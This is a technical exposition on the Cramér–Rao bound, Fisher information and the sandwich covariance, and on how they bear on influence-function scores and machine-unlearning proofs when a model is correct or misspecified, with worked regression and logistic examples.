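Sourati and colleagues restate the textbook theorem for classifiers. As n grows, the distribution of √n(θ̂ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the true parameter, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance F⁻¹. In large samples, then, the fit's errors are about as small as the bound allows. The theorem assumes that the labels follow the model at θ₀, that different parameters give different distributions, that the log-probabilities have three continuous derivatives, and that F has an inverse. Even then it guarantees only that some sequence of stationary points converges to θ₀, so Sourati and colleagues assume in addition that training finds the right one. (If the model is wrong, the large-sample covariance is the sandwich H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n.)

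Neural networks violate the second assumption. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. An estimator's average depends only on the distribution of the data, so it cannot equal both weight vectors, and no unbiased estimator of the weights exists. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) treats the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix as determining the least mean squared error of any unbiased estimator of a network's weights. The algebra is standard, but the result applies to no estimator of weights with this symmetry, because none is unbiased.

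For an identifiable model, the maximum of uᵀF⁻¹u over unit vectors u is the largest eigenvalue of F⁻¹, which is also its spectral norm. So when H = F, ‖H⁻¹‖/n is the Cramér–Rao lower bound on the variance of an unbiased estimator in the worst-determined direction. If the model is well specified and n is large, the maximum-likelihood estimate has roughly that variance in that direction.

### Two nearly identical features

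For example, a linear regression might have n = 1,000 examples, no intercept, normal noise of variance 1, and two features with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.99. With the loss ½(prediction − y)², H and F both equal the matrix with rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). Its eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two coefficients.

| Direction | Eigenvalue of F | Eigenvalue of F⁻¹ | Least standard error | Eigenvalue of (F + 0.1I)⁻¹ |
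|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, (1, 1)/√2 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.48 |
| Difference, (1, −1)/√2 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.316 | 9.1 |

The two features nearly always move together, so the data determine their combined effect well but provide little information about which feature produces it. The norm of F⁻¹ is 100, so the standard error along the difference direction is at least √(100/1,000) ≈ 0.316.

Damping of 0.1 cuts the norm to about 9. Dividing by n and taking the square root would suggest a standard error of 0.095, but the data have not changed and the least-squares fit still has a standard error of 0.316. The smaller figure would be right for someone who believed, before seeing any data, that each coefficient was normally distributed around zero with variance 0.01, because that belief supplies all the extra precision.

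Damping changes influence scores too. Suppose a training example has features (1.1, 0.9), a test example has features (1, −1), and the model predicts 1 too high on both. Each gradient is the prediction error times the features, and the influence score is 20. Deleting the training example should raise the test loss by 0.020, and refitting without it raises the loss by 0.0203. With damping of 0.1, the score is 1.8, which is 11 times too small. A penalty in the training objective would justify adding its curvature to H, but this regression has no penalty.

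### Why the bound gives no ceiling

As the correlation between the features approaches 1, the norm of F⁻¹ grows without limit, reaching 1,000 at a correlation of 0.999. The Cramér–Rao bound still holds, but it implies only that every unbiased estimator becomes less precise. It gives an upper limit on ‖F⁻¹‖ only if we already know that some unbiased estimator has variance of at most V in every direction, in which case ‖F⁻¹‖ ≤ nV. Taking V from the usual formula for the fit's variance would be circular, because that formula is F⁻¹/n.

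Proofs in machine unlearning, which tries to remove a training example's effect from a model without full retraining, often need an upper bound on ‖H⁻¹‖. They use it to limit the predicted parameter change, (1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ, whose length is at most (1/n)‖H⁻¹‖‖gᵢ‖. The bound usually comes from an assumption about curvature. In *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, Pan, Ying and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex near the solution. This means that every eigenvalue of H there is at least some μ > 0, so ‖H⁻¹‖ ≤ 1/μ.

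*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) has a separate lemma for the ceiling, which holds with high probability over the sampled data. In its notation H is a sum over examples and the norm of the inverse is of order 1/n, so for an averaged H the norm stays bounded. The analysis then compares the inverse Hessians at the fitted and the true parameters with the identity

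A⁻¹ − B⁻¹ = A⁻¹(B − A)B⁻¹,

in which the size of the inverse enters twice.

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bounds the squared error between an influence computed from n examples and its value for the whole population. The bound is proportional to 1/(μn), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the population Hessian. In the regression above, μ is 0.01, so the bound is 100 times larger than it would be with μ = 1.

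An upper bound on the curvature also gives only a lower bound on its inverse. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) shows that the second derivatives of cross-entropy and squared error with respect to the model's outputs are bounded. For softmax cross-entropy, the matrix of these derivatives is diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue is at most ½. If the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters are also bounded, then F is bounded above and F⁻¹ is bounded below. An unlearning proof that inferred an upper bound on ‖H⁻¹‖ from the Cramér–Rao bound would make the same mistake about the direction of the inequality.

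### A limit on one influence score

The Cramér–Rao bound does not limit individual influence scores, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does. If H is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, then aᵀH⁻¹b is an inner product of a and b, and

|gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ| ≤ √(gₜᵀH⁻¹gₜ × gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ).

The right-hand side is the square root of the product of the two self-influences. With only one parameter, the two sides are always equal. For the coin at p = 0.7, a tail has self-influence 0.49/0.21 = 2.33 and a head has 0.09/0.21 = 0.43. The square root of their product is 1, which equals the magnitude of the influence score between them.

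In the regression, the training example has self-influence 3.0 and the test example has 200, so the score between them can be at most 24.5. The actual score is 20. The norm-based limit, ‖gₜ‖‖H⁻¹‖‖gᵢ‖, is much looser, at 201. It is loose because F is itself an average of outer products of gradients, so typical training gradients have small components in the directions where F⁻¹ is large. If the labels come from the model, the average self-influence over the training inputs is the trace of F⁻¹F, which equals the number of parameters. That is 2 here, even though the norm of F⁻¹ is 100. The test example has a much higher self-influence because its features have opposite signs, which almost never happens in the training data.

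Self-influence computed with F also measures how much the loss on a fixed example varies from one training set to another. Sourati and colleagues show that, in large samples from a well-specified model, the variance of this loss is about gᵀF⁻¹g/n, provided that its gradient at the true parameters is not zero. For the test example above, the variance is 0.2, so the standard error is 0.45. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator of that loss can have a lower variance.

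Individual self-influences can be far above the average of 2. In logistic regression, if the model gives a training example's actual label probability q, the example's self-influence can be as large as n(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01, as might happen with a mislabelled example, the maximum is 99n. In *IMU*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found very large scores in an unlearning method that computes influence only for a network's last layer, where the loss is convex. A single score could dominate the weighted average that guides their updates, so they smooth and truncate the scores first.

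The Cauchy–Schwarz limit fails if H has a negative eigenvalue. Suppose H⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. The gradient (1, 1) then has self-influence zero, yet its score with the gradient (1, 0) is 1. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 for a ResNet, an image-recognition network. Damping would have to exceed about 5 to make that Hessian positive definite, and the regularisation used was of order 0.0001. F never has negative eigenvalues, so H did not equal F in those experiments, and its inverse cannot be interpreted as a variance.

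### The norm depends on units

The norm of the inverse Hessian means little without the units of the parameters. If the regression's first feature is recorded in a unit one tenth the size, its values become ten times larger, its coefficient becomes ten times smaller, and the norm of F⁻¹ falls from 100 to 50.7. Rescaling both features this way lowers the norm to 1, although the data contain as much information as before and the predictions are the same.

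Self-influence does not have this problem. Let θ′ = Aθ for an invertible matrix A. The chain rule gives g′ = A⁻ᵀg and F′ = A⁻ᵀFA⁻¹, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ, and therefore

g′ᵀF′⁻¹g′ = gᵀA⁻¹(AF⁻¹Aᵀ)A⁻ᵀg = gᵀF⁻¹g.

Fisher and colleagues avoid the dependence on units by measuring the length of a parameter change v as √(vᵀHv). When v = H⁻¹g, the squared length is the self-influence gᵀH⁻¹g.

Pan and colleagues instead measure how hard an example is to unlearn by the ordinary length of H⁻¹g. They suggest dividing by the average length over the dataset, which cancels a change of units that affects all parameters equally, but not one that affects only some. For example, if H⁻¹g is (3, 0) for one example and (0, 2) for another, the first ranks higher. If a change of units makes the first parameter's values ten times smaller, the vectors become (0.3, 0) and (0, 2), and the order reverses. Their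 definition uses the length of H⁻¹g, but their proof uses gᵀH⁻¹g. Their printed formula for approximating H⁻¹g averages vvᵀg over random vectors v, which on average returns g because the formula does not contain H.

### RelatIF's normalisation

Barshan and colleagues derive their normalised influence scores, which they call RelatIF, by asking which example could change the test loss most if reweighting it may change the model only by a fixed amount. They measure the change in the model as the mean squared change in loss, with labels drawn from the model. Reweighting example i by ε changes the loss on an example with gradient g by about −εgᵀF⁻¹gᵢ. Averaging the square gives

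ε²gᵢᵀF⁻¹E[ggᵀ]F⁻¹gᵢ = ε²gᵢᵀF⁻¹gᵢ,

because E[ggᵀ] is F when the labels come from the model. If this may not exceed δ², the largest allowed |ε| is δ/√(gᵢᵀF⁻¹gᵢ), so the best example is the one with the largest

|gₜᵀF⁻¹gᵢ| / √(gᵢᵀF⁻¹gᵢ).

The cancellation depends on F appearing in both places. If the influence uses an H that differs from F, the same constraint makes the denominator √(gᵢᵀH⁻¹FH⁻¹gᵢ).

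Dividing again by the square root of the test example's self-influence would not change the ranking, but it would put the result between 0 and 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz limit. Barshan and colleagues interpret the signed version as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients under the inner product aᵀF⁻¹b. They also tried dividing by the ordinary length of H⁻¹gᵢ, which depends on units. They compared the top training examples for 10,000 test images in a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and for another 10,000 in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

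| Score | Distinct top examples, digits | Mean probability of their labels | Distinct top examples, CIFAR-10 | Mean probability of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| Divided by the length of H⁻¹gᵢ | 8,582 | 0.93 | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| Divided by √(self-influence) | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |

Both normalisations returned far more varied and typical examples than plain influence did. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues then deleted the top training example and retrained. The test loss rose by an average of 0.0106 with plain influence and 0.0086 with the self-influence version, a difference smaller than either standard error (0.0023 and 0.0028). The root of the summed squared changes in training losses differed much more, at 0.879 with plain influence and 0.068 with the self-influence version. The normalised scores thus found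 examples with a similar effect on the test image and far less effect on everything else. The two normalisations performed almost identically, so independence from units is a stronger reason to prefer self-influence than these results are.

### Singular Fisher matrices

If F has a zero eigenvalue, some direction v satisfies vᵀFv = 0, and the inequality in the proof becomes (uᵀv)² ≤ 0, which requires u to be perpendicular to v. A quantity that changes along v therefore has no unbiased estimator with finite variance. For quantities that do not change in any such direction, the bound still holds with the pseudo-inverse F⁺ in place of F⁻¹. The pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged.

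The logits of a softmax are an example, since adding a constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) applies the pseudo-inverse to an expected reward ρᵀp, where ρ lists the reward for each outcome. The Fisher matrix for the logits is A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logits is Aρ. The bound for one observation is then ρᵀAA⁺Aρ = ρᵀAρ, which is the variance of a single reward. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward is 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the others, the bound is 0.21. No such bound exists for a single logit, because the data cannot determine its absolute level.

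Another option is to remove the undetermined direction from the estimation problem. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) estimates the appeal of several items from people's rankings, which depend only on differences in appeal. The error of its estimators is perpendicular to the vector of all ones, and its bound on their total squared error is the sum of 1/λ over the remaining eigenvalues λ of the full dataset's Fisher information.

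For a softmax model with H = F, training gradients have no component in the directions where F is zero, because any such component would make F positive there. A test gradient can have a component in these directions, but a score computed with the pseudoinverse F⁺ ignores it. Using F⁺ therefore assumes that deleting a training example does not move the parameters in directions that the training data do not determine.

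### Biased estimators

An estimator that always returns the same guess has zero variance, so bias must alter the bound. Let m(θ) be the estimator's average and M the matrix of derivatives of m with respect to θ. In the proof M replaces the identity, which gives

Cov(T) ⪰ MF⁻¹Mᵀ/n.

*Machine learning phase transitions* (2023) also states this version, but its formula transposes the wrong factor, given how it defines the derivative matrix. For a constant guess, M is zero, so the bound is zero too. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, where the bias is m(θ) − θ.

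Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients, is a more useful case. A penalty of 0.05‖θ‖² in the correlated regression adds 0.1 to each eigenvalue of H. Along the difference direction, this multiplies the least-squares estimate by 0.01/0.11 = 0.091. The standard error drops from 0.316 to 0.029, which equals the Cramér–Rao bound for an estimator with this bias, but the estimate now falls short of the true value by 91% on average. Its mean squared error is lower than that of least squares only if the true value in that direction is smaller than about 0.35 in absolute value. The standard error of 0.095 computed from the damped inverse divided by n is wrong for both estimators.

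A lower bound on an estimator's error is useful in privacy research, where the estimator is an attacker. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who sees a model trained with deliberately added random noise, knows every training example but one, and tries to reconstruct the missing one. They treat the missing example as the unknown parameter and the trained model as the observation. If η² is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting Fisher matrix, an unbiased attacker's mean squared error per coordinate is at least 1/η². If the training procedure just releases a number plus normal noise of variance σ², this bound is σ², and the attacker attains it by using the released value as the estimate.

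For biased attackers, Guo and colleagues use the version of the bound with derivatives and add the squared bias. An attacker who ignores the model and always guesses the middle of the plausible range has zero variance, so all of the error is squared bias. The 1/η² guarantee does not cover that guess, which can be close to the truth by luck or from prior knowledge.

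## What changes when the model is wrong

The Cramér–Rao bound and the large-sample theorem for maximum likelihood both assume that some parameter value reproduces the distribution of the data, which is seldom true of real data. Without that assumption, the fitted parameter still converges to a definite value as the sample grows, and gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ still gives the first-order effect of deleting an example from the fit. However, standard errors computed from F⁻¹ are usually wrong, and influence scores computed with F are wrong in only some models.

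### The closest parameter

Let p* be the actual probability of a label given its input and p_θ the model's probability. As n grows, the average training loss at θ approaches its expected value, E[−log p_θ(y | x)], where the expectation runs over the actual distribution of the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is

D(p* ‖ p_θ) = E[log p*(y | x) − log p_θ(y | x)].

The expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The entropy does not depend on θ, so whichever θ minimises the expected loss also minimises the divergence. A maximum-likelihood fit therefore converges to the parameter θ* whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. Statisticians call θ* the pseudo-true parameter.

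Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood with an incorrect model*, fits a normal distribution to data from a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 1. As the sample grows, the fitted mean and variance converge to the gamma's, which are both 4, but the skewness stays wrong because a normal distribution is symmetric and the gamma is not. Breheny adds that the normal model estimates the mean 12% less efficiently than the gamma model would. This figure assumes the rate is known. If shape and rate are both unknown, both models estimate the mean with the sample average, so they are equally efficient.

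According to the history in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017), Peter Huber proved in 1967 that the fit converges and its errors become normally distributed. In 1972, Hirotugu Akaike identified the limit as the minimiser of the divergence. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) brought these results into one framework and showed that the standard likelihood-based tests are invalid when the model is wrong. The convergence result assumes that the minimiser θ* is unique, which is false for neural networks with interchangeable hidden units.

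### From influence to the sandwich covariance

The influence function also gives how much the fitted parameters vary around θ*. Let H and C be the expected Hessian and the expected outer product of gradients at θ*, with the whole data distribution treated as the training set. Moving a small share ε of the weight onto a point with gradient g shifts the minimiser by −εH⁻¹g. Fisher and colleagues define influence this way for any data distribution, without requiring the model to be right.

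A sample of n examples puts weight 1/n on each of its own points. To first order the effects of these points add up:

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −(1/n) Σᵢ H⁻¹gᵢ.

The expected gradient at θ* is zero, so each term has mean zero, and the covariance of H⁻¹gᵢ is H⁻¹CH⁻¹. If the examples are independent, averaging n of them divides the covariance by n:

Cov(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n.

This is the sandwich covariance. Breheny describes H, the "bread", as the sensitivity of the score to the parameters and C, the "meat", as the randomness of the score. The estimate gets more precise as sensitivity rises and less precise as randomness rises. If the model is right, H and C both equal F in expectation, and the formula reduces to F⁻¹/n. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, notes that the estimation errors often stay normal even under severe misspecification because the central limit theorem is robust. Only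 their variance differs from the Fisher formula.

In practice, one computes both matrices at θ̂ from the training data. The sandwich then exactly equals the sum, over training examples, of the outer product of the predicted change (1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ with itself. For the coin, the predicted change in the logit is −0.143 for deleting a head and 0.333 for deleting a tail, so the sum is 7 × 0.143² + 3 × 0.333² = 0.476. The Fisher formula gives the same number, 1/(10 × 0.21), because C = F at that fit.

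The same arithmetic gives the large-sample variance of the loss on a fixed test example as gₜᵀH⁻¹CH⁻¹gₜ/n, which equals the sum of the squared influence scores on that example divided by n². A full set of scores computed with H therefore gives a standard error for the test loss even when the model is wrong, provided the training examples are independent and the test gradient at θ* is not zero.

### A regression with the wrong noise variance

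Suppose a linear regression has one coefficient, no intercept, 100 examples and a mean squared feature of 1. The loss is ½(θx − y)², which is the negative log-likelihood for normal noise of variance 1. The noise actually has variance 4 and is independent of the feature.

The second derivative of each example's loss is x², so H = 1. Each squared gradient is x² times the squared prediction error. Labels drawn from the model would have errors with variance 1, so F = 1. The actual errors have variance 4, so C = 4, apart from sampling error.

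The standard error is √(1/100) = 0.1 from F⁻¹ and √(4/100) = 0.2 from the sandwich. The second is correct because the variance of a least-squares coefficient is the noise variance divided by the sum of squared features, here 4/100. A nominal 95% confidence interval based on 0.1 would contain the true coefficient only about 67% of the time.

Assuming the wrong variance does not affect the influence calculation. A training example with a feature of 2 and a label 3 units above the fitted line has a gradient of −6, so deleting it should change the coefficient by −0.06. Refitting without it changes the coefficient by −0.0625. Correcting the assumed variance to 4 divides every gradient and the Hessian by 4, so the predicted change is still −0.06. Influence scores on a test loss are also divided by 4, but only because the test loss itself is, so their ranking is the same. With the corrected variance,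 H, F and C are all 0.25 and the standard error from F⁻¹ is 0.2.

### Which matrices separate

Other kinds of error affect the matrices differently. In the table, "correct" means correct to first order as a prediction of how deleting an example changes the fit.

| What is wrong | H | F | C | Scores with H | Scores with F | Standard error from F⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance, in a linear regression | 1 | 1 | 4 | correct | correct | 50% too small |
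| Shape of the noise: a normal distribution fitted to Laplace data (variance parameter) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | correct | correct | 37% too small |
| Mean, in a logistic regression | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.202 | correct | correct | 23% too large |
| Mean, with a logit that is nonlinear in the parameter | 0.392 | 0.492 | 0.445 | correct | 20% too small | 16% too small |

The column for scores with H never changes because the derivation of the influence formula makes no use of where the data came from.

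Fortunati and colleagues use the second row's mismatch as their example of a wrong model. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, but the fitted normal still matches its mean and variance (taken to be 1 in the table), which is enough to make H = F. However, squared deviations vary more under heavy tails, so C is 2.5 times as large as H for the variance parameter. The standard error of the mean is still correct.

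The Hessian H can equal the Fisher information F even when the model is wrong. Suppose a logistic regression has the logit θx, half the inputs are 1 and half are 2, and the fraction of examples with label 1 is 0.531 at x = 1 and 0.981 at x = 2. No θ produces both fractions. The cross-entropy loss is lowest at θ = 1, where the model predicts 0.731 and 0.881. These predictions are 0.2 too high and 0.1 too low, and the errors cancel when each is multiplied by its x. H still equals F because the logit is linear in θ, and the same is true of any softmax model whose logits are linear in its parameters, no matter how badly it fits.

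C depends on the labels, and here it is a third smaller than H. If the errors had the opposite signs, with label fractions of 0.931 and 0.781, C would be 0.414 and the standard error from F⁻¹ would be 14% too small. The statistician Andreas Buja and his co-authors find that the two kinds of standard error can also differ by any amount in either direction for linear regression.

Random inputs add to the variability of a wrong model's coefficients. Of the 0.202 in the logistic example, 0.162 comes from the randomness of the labels at each input. The other 0.040 arises because the proportions of 1s and 2s among the inputs vary between samples, and the wrong model's fit depends on those proportions. This second part is zero in a correct model, and an analyst who treats the inputs as fixed should leave it out.

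The last row is the earlier two-input counterexample, where H and F differ because of the logit's curvature. If a nonlinear model has the right mean and only the noise variance is wrong, the errors average to zero at each input, so H and F differ only by sampling error.

### Whether the closest parameter is worth estimating

David Freedman criticized the routine use of the sandwich estimator in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*, written in 2006 and reprinted in 2009. He argued that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance, but the parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. Freedman, as quoted by Breheny, saw no clear reason to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". The formula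 also ignores bias.

The regression with the wrong noise variance fits neither case of Freedman's argument. Its coefficient converges to the true one, yet the usual standard error is half what it should be. But Freedman was mainly interested in labels that are 0 or 1, where his argument is harder to counter. The mean of a binary label determines its whole distribution, so if the labels are independent, the variance can be wrong only if the predicted probabilities are wrong too. The same applies to a softmax classifier.

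Buja and his co-authors accept the description but dispute that it describes a defect. They treat the slopes of a regression as summaries of the joint distribution of inputs and labels, defined whether or not a linear model holds. One drawback is that the slopes then depend on which inputs are common. In the logistic example, if three quarters of the inputs were 1 and the label fractions at each input stayed the same, the closest θ would fall from 1 to 0.66. If the model were correct, θ would be the same for either mix. Breheny finds both positions strong and recommends repairing the model rather than adjusting its standard errors.

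Freedman's objection concerns inference about a population, so it is much weaker against influence scores. A score predicts how one fit would change if an example were removed, and that change exists even if θ* has no scientific interpretation. The objection applies again when someone uses the scores to compute a standard error, as in the formula for the variance of the test loss.

### Two checks on the model

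Since gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ is a single number, it equals the trace of H⁻¹gᵢgᵢᵀ. Averaging over the training set gives

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ = tr(H⁻¹C).

If the model is right and n is large, H and C are nearly equal, so the average self-influence is close to the number of parameters. In the regression, the average is 4 instead of 1. In the logistic example, it is 0.66.

The trace also measures overfitting. In *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) consider how adding a new example to the training set lowers the loss on that example, by about 1/(n + 1) times its self-influence. Averaged over new examples, this reduction is roughly the gap between the loss on unseen data and the loss on training data, so the gap is about tr(H⁻¹C)/(n + 1). For the regression this is 0.04. The Takeuchi criterion keeps the trace, while Akaike's information criterion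 assumes a correct model and replaces the trace with the number of parameters, which would give 0.01.

The trace of H⁻¹C can hide errors that offset each other. If the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5, the trace is 2, as it should be for two parameters, even though one standard error is too large and the other too small. Damping also lowers the trace. Adding 3 to the regression's Hessian would reduce it from 4 to 1.

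A trace that is too low may only mean that the model has many parameters for its data, because fitting shrinks the errors on the training examples, which shrinks C. In a correct linear regression with 50 parameters, 100 examples and equal leverage (each example has the same potential influence on the fit), the expected trace is 25 instead of 50. Singh and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by averaging the gradients over new data while taking H from the training set.

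White's information matrix test compares the matrices entry by entry. For each example, it subtracts the second derivatives of the loss from the outer product of the gradient. The average of these differences is C − H, which has expectation zero at the true parameters of a correct model. The test divides the square of this average by an estimate of the average's variance that accounts for the parameters having been estimated. In large samples from a correct model, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per entry.

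In the regression, the average difference is 3. If every feature is 1 or −1 and the noise is normal, the individual differences have a variance of 32, so their average over 100 examples has a standard error of 0.57. The observed average difference is 5.3 standard errors from zero, so the test rejects the model.

A symmetric matrix for p parameters has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 500,500 for a model with 1,000 parameters. Ordinary amounts of data are not enough to estimate the covariance of that many entries. One can test a selection instead, and *Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators* (2021) describes White's test as using some or all of the entries. Even with few parameters, the test performs poorly in small samples.

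A model can also pass both checks when its predictions are badly wrong. Suppose a logistic regression has the logit θx, the inputs are −1 and 1 in equal numbers, and 90% of the labels are 1 at both inputs. The closest θ is 0, so the model predicts a probability of ½ everywhere. Every squared gradient and every second derivative is then 0.25, so C equals H exactly. The standard error of θ from F⁻¹ is correct, even though the predicted probabilities are off by 0.4.

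Neither check detects dependence between examples. Entering every example twice leaves H and C unchanged, but the sandwich formula then divides by 2n instead of n, so the standard error falls by 29% with no new information. Breheny notes that for time series and other dependent data, the meat of the sandwich needs extra terms for the correlations.

The checks have a more basic limitation for influence estimation, because they both compare H with C, while replacing H by F requires H = F. The regression fails both checks even though H = F. A model can also pass both checks when H and F differ. If the second derivative of the logit at input B in the two-input model were 0.92 instead of 2, H and C would both be 0.445, while F would still be 0.492. Computing the difference between H and F directly shows whether F is safe to use in an influence formula.

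### The misspecified Cramér–Rao bound

Quang Vuong extended the Cramér–Rao bound to wrong models in 1986. In the present notation, the misspecified bound is

Cov(T) ⪰ H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n,

where T is an estimator of θ*. The right-hand side is the sandwich covariance, so a maximum-likelihood fit attains the bound in large samples even though its model is wrong. (Fortunati and colleagues define their version of H without the minus sign that makes it positive. The sign cancels in the sandwich but would make the trace check come out negative.)

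The misspecified Cramér-Rao bound does not hold for every estimator that is unbiased for θ*, although many papers apply it as if it did. *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (Khatib, Harel and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a counterexample. Suppose ten instruments measure the same quantity. The model assumes that each has variance 1, but the first actually has variance 0.01. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the average of the ten readings, and its variance is (0.01 + 9)/100 ≈ 0.09, which is also the misspecified bound. An estimator that reports only the first reading is also unbiased, and its variance is 0.01, which is below the bound.

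Khatib and colleagues repair the theorem by restricting the estimators it covers. Let S be the sum of the model's scores at θ*. Besides being unbiased, T must satisfy

Cov(T, S) = H⁻¹C.

The rest of the proof follows the ordinary Cramér–Rao argument. S has covariance nC, so for any vectors u and v the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(uᵀH⁻¹Cv)² ≤ Var(uᵀT) × n vᵀCv.

Choosing v = H⁻¹u and dividing by uᵀH⁻¹CH⁻¹u gives the bound. If the model is right, H = C, and the condition becomes the one that unbiasedness implies in the ordinary proof. In the example with ten instruments, the condition requires a covariance of 0.901 with the score. The first reading has a covariance of 0.01, so the theorem does not cover it.

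Khatib and colleagues justify the condition by considering someone who knows only the assumed model and could not know which instrument to trust. The condition is still strong. Any estimator that satisfies it equals θ* + H⁻¹S/n, the large-sample form of the maximum-likelihood fit, plus a part uncorrelated with S that can only add variance. The repaired bound is therefore close to a restatement of the sandwich covariance, and it leaves open whether another method could outperform the fit. The ordinary bound is more informative because it covers every unbiased estimator.

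‖H⁻¹‖ loses its statistical meaning when the model is wrong. In the regression with the wrong noise variance, ‖H⁻¹‖/n is 0.01, but the variance of the fit is 0.04. Khatib and colleagues work through the same kind of mismatch for repeated measurements. The assumed variance cancels out of their bound, which is the true noise variance divided by the number of measurements.

### Influence estimates from a finite sample

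The bound mentioned earlier, on the error in H⁻¹g when it comes from n examples and not from the whole population, does not require a correct model. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence Diagnostics under Self-concordance*, the published version of their earlier preprint, state it in full. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the squared error is at most

R²d²/(μn).

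Here μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the population Hessian, and R limits how quickly the curvature can change as the parameters move. The population value of tr(H⁻¹C) is d, which Fisher and colleagues call the effective dimension. It equals the number of parameters in a correct model but can be far smaller or far larger in a wrong one. The number of parameters enters only through a logarithm.

The proof needs n to be large compared with R²d/μ. It also needs a convex loss with a unique minimiser, gradients without heavy tails, and second derivatives that concentrate around their average. Logistic regression with bounded inputs meets these conditions if the population Hessian is invertible.

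In the regression with the wrong noise variance, d is 4 instead of 1, so the bound is 16 times as large as it would be with noise of variance 1. The actual squared error is proportional to the noise variance, so it grows only about fourfold. The bound gives the right rate in n but is a poor estimate of how much a wrong model increases the error.

A second theorem bounds the gap between the influence function and the actual effect of giving a point a small extra weight ε. When ε is near 1/n, the squared gap is again at most of order 1/n, and the bound depends on d and μ through R²d/μ. These results support using H⁻¹g to estimate both the population influence and the effect of a small reweighting. They do not extend to F⁻¹g, which may converge to something else when the model is misspecified.

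Fisher and colleagues tested the first bound on simulated regressions with nine features and on two real datasets, on health in Oregon and on household consumption. They treated each full real dataset as the population, so θ* existed whether or not a linear model was right. The error stayed below the bound in every case. In the simulations it fell at the predicted rate of 1/n. The regression on the Oregon data roughly followed that rate, but the classification task on the same data and the regression on consumption did not. They suggest this may be because a full dataset is too imprecise a stand-in for the population.

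The theorem does not apply to the two fine-tuned language models because their loss is not convex. Their Hessians had negative eigenvalues and needed damping. On a question-answering task, the error in the influence estimates fell about tenfold as the number of training examples rose from 40 to 300. On a text-continuation task, the error barely changed with the number of training examples and varied widely between examples.

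## Which labels to use when computing the Fisher

The Fisher F averages over labels drawn from the model's predictions, but a training set supplies only one label per input. A program can go through every possible label, sample labels from the model's predictions, or use the training labels. Using the training labels gives the empirical Fisher C, which differs from F when the model is wrong and also when a flexible model has fitted its training labels too closely.

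### Three procedures and their costs

For a classifier with K classes, the exact Fisher takes four steps:

1. For each training input, compute the probabilities p₁, …, p_K.
2. For each class k, compute the gradient of −log pₖ and take its outer product.
3. Multiply each outer product by pₖ and add up the K results.
4. Average over the training inputs.

The sampled Fisher replaces the sum over classes with a random draw:

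1. For each training input, compute the probabilities and draw one label from them.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on that label, holding the label fixed while differentiating.
3. Average the outer products over the training inputs.

The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient of the loss on its training label.
2. Average the outer products.

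The main cost is the number of backward passes, each of which computes the gradient of one number with respect to all the parameters.

| Procedure | Backward passes per input | Result | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | K | F | n(K − 1) |
| Sampled | 1 | unbiased estimate of F | n |
| Training label | 1, or none if the gradients are already stored | C | n |

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* describes C as "essentially free" for anyone already computing the training gradient. This slightly understates the computation, because ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients in a batch, and C needs each example's gradient separately. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the sampled Fisher also needs separate gradients and takes the same amount of computation.

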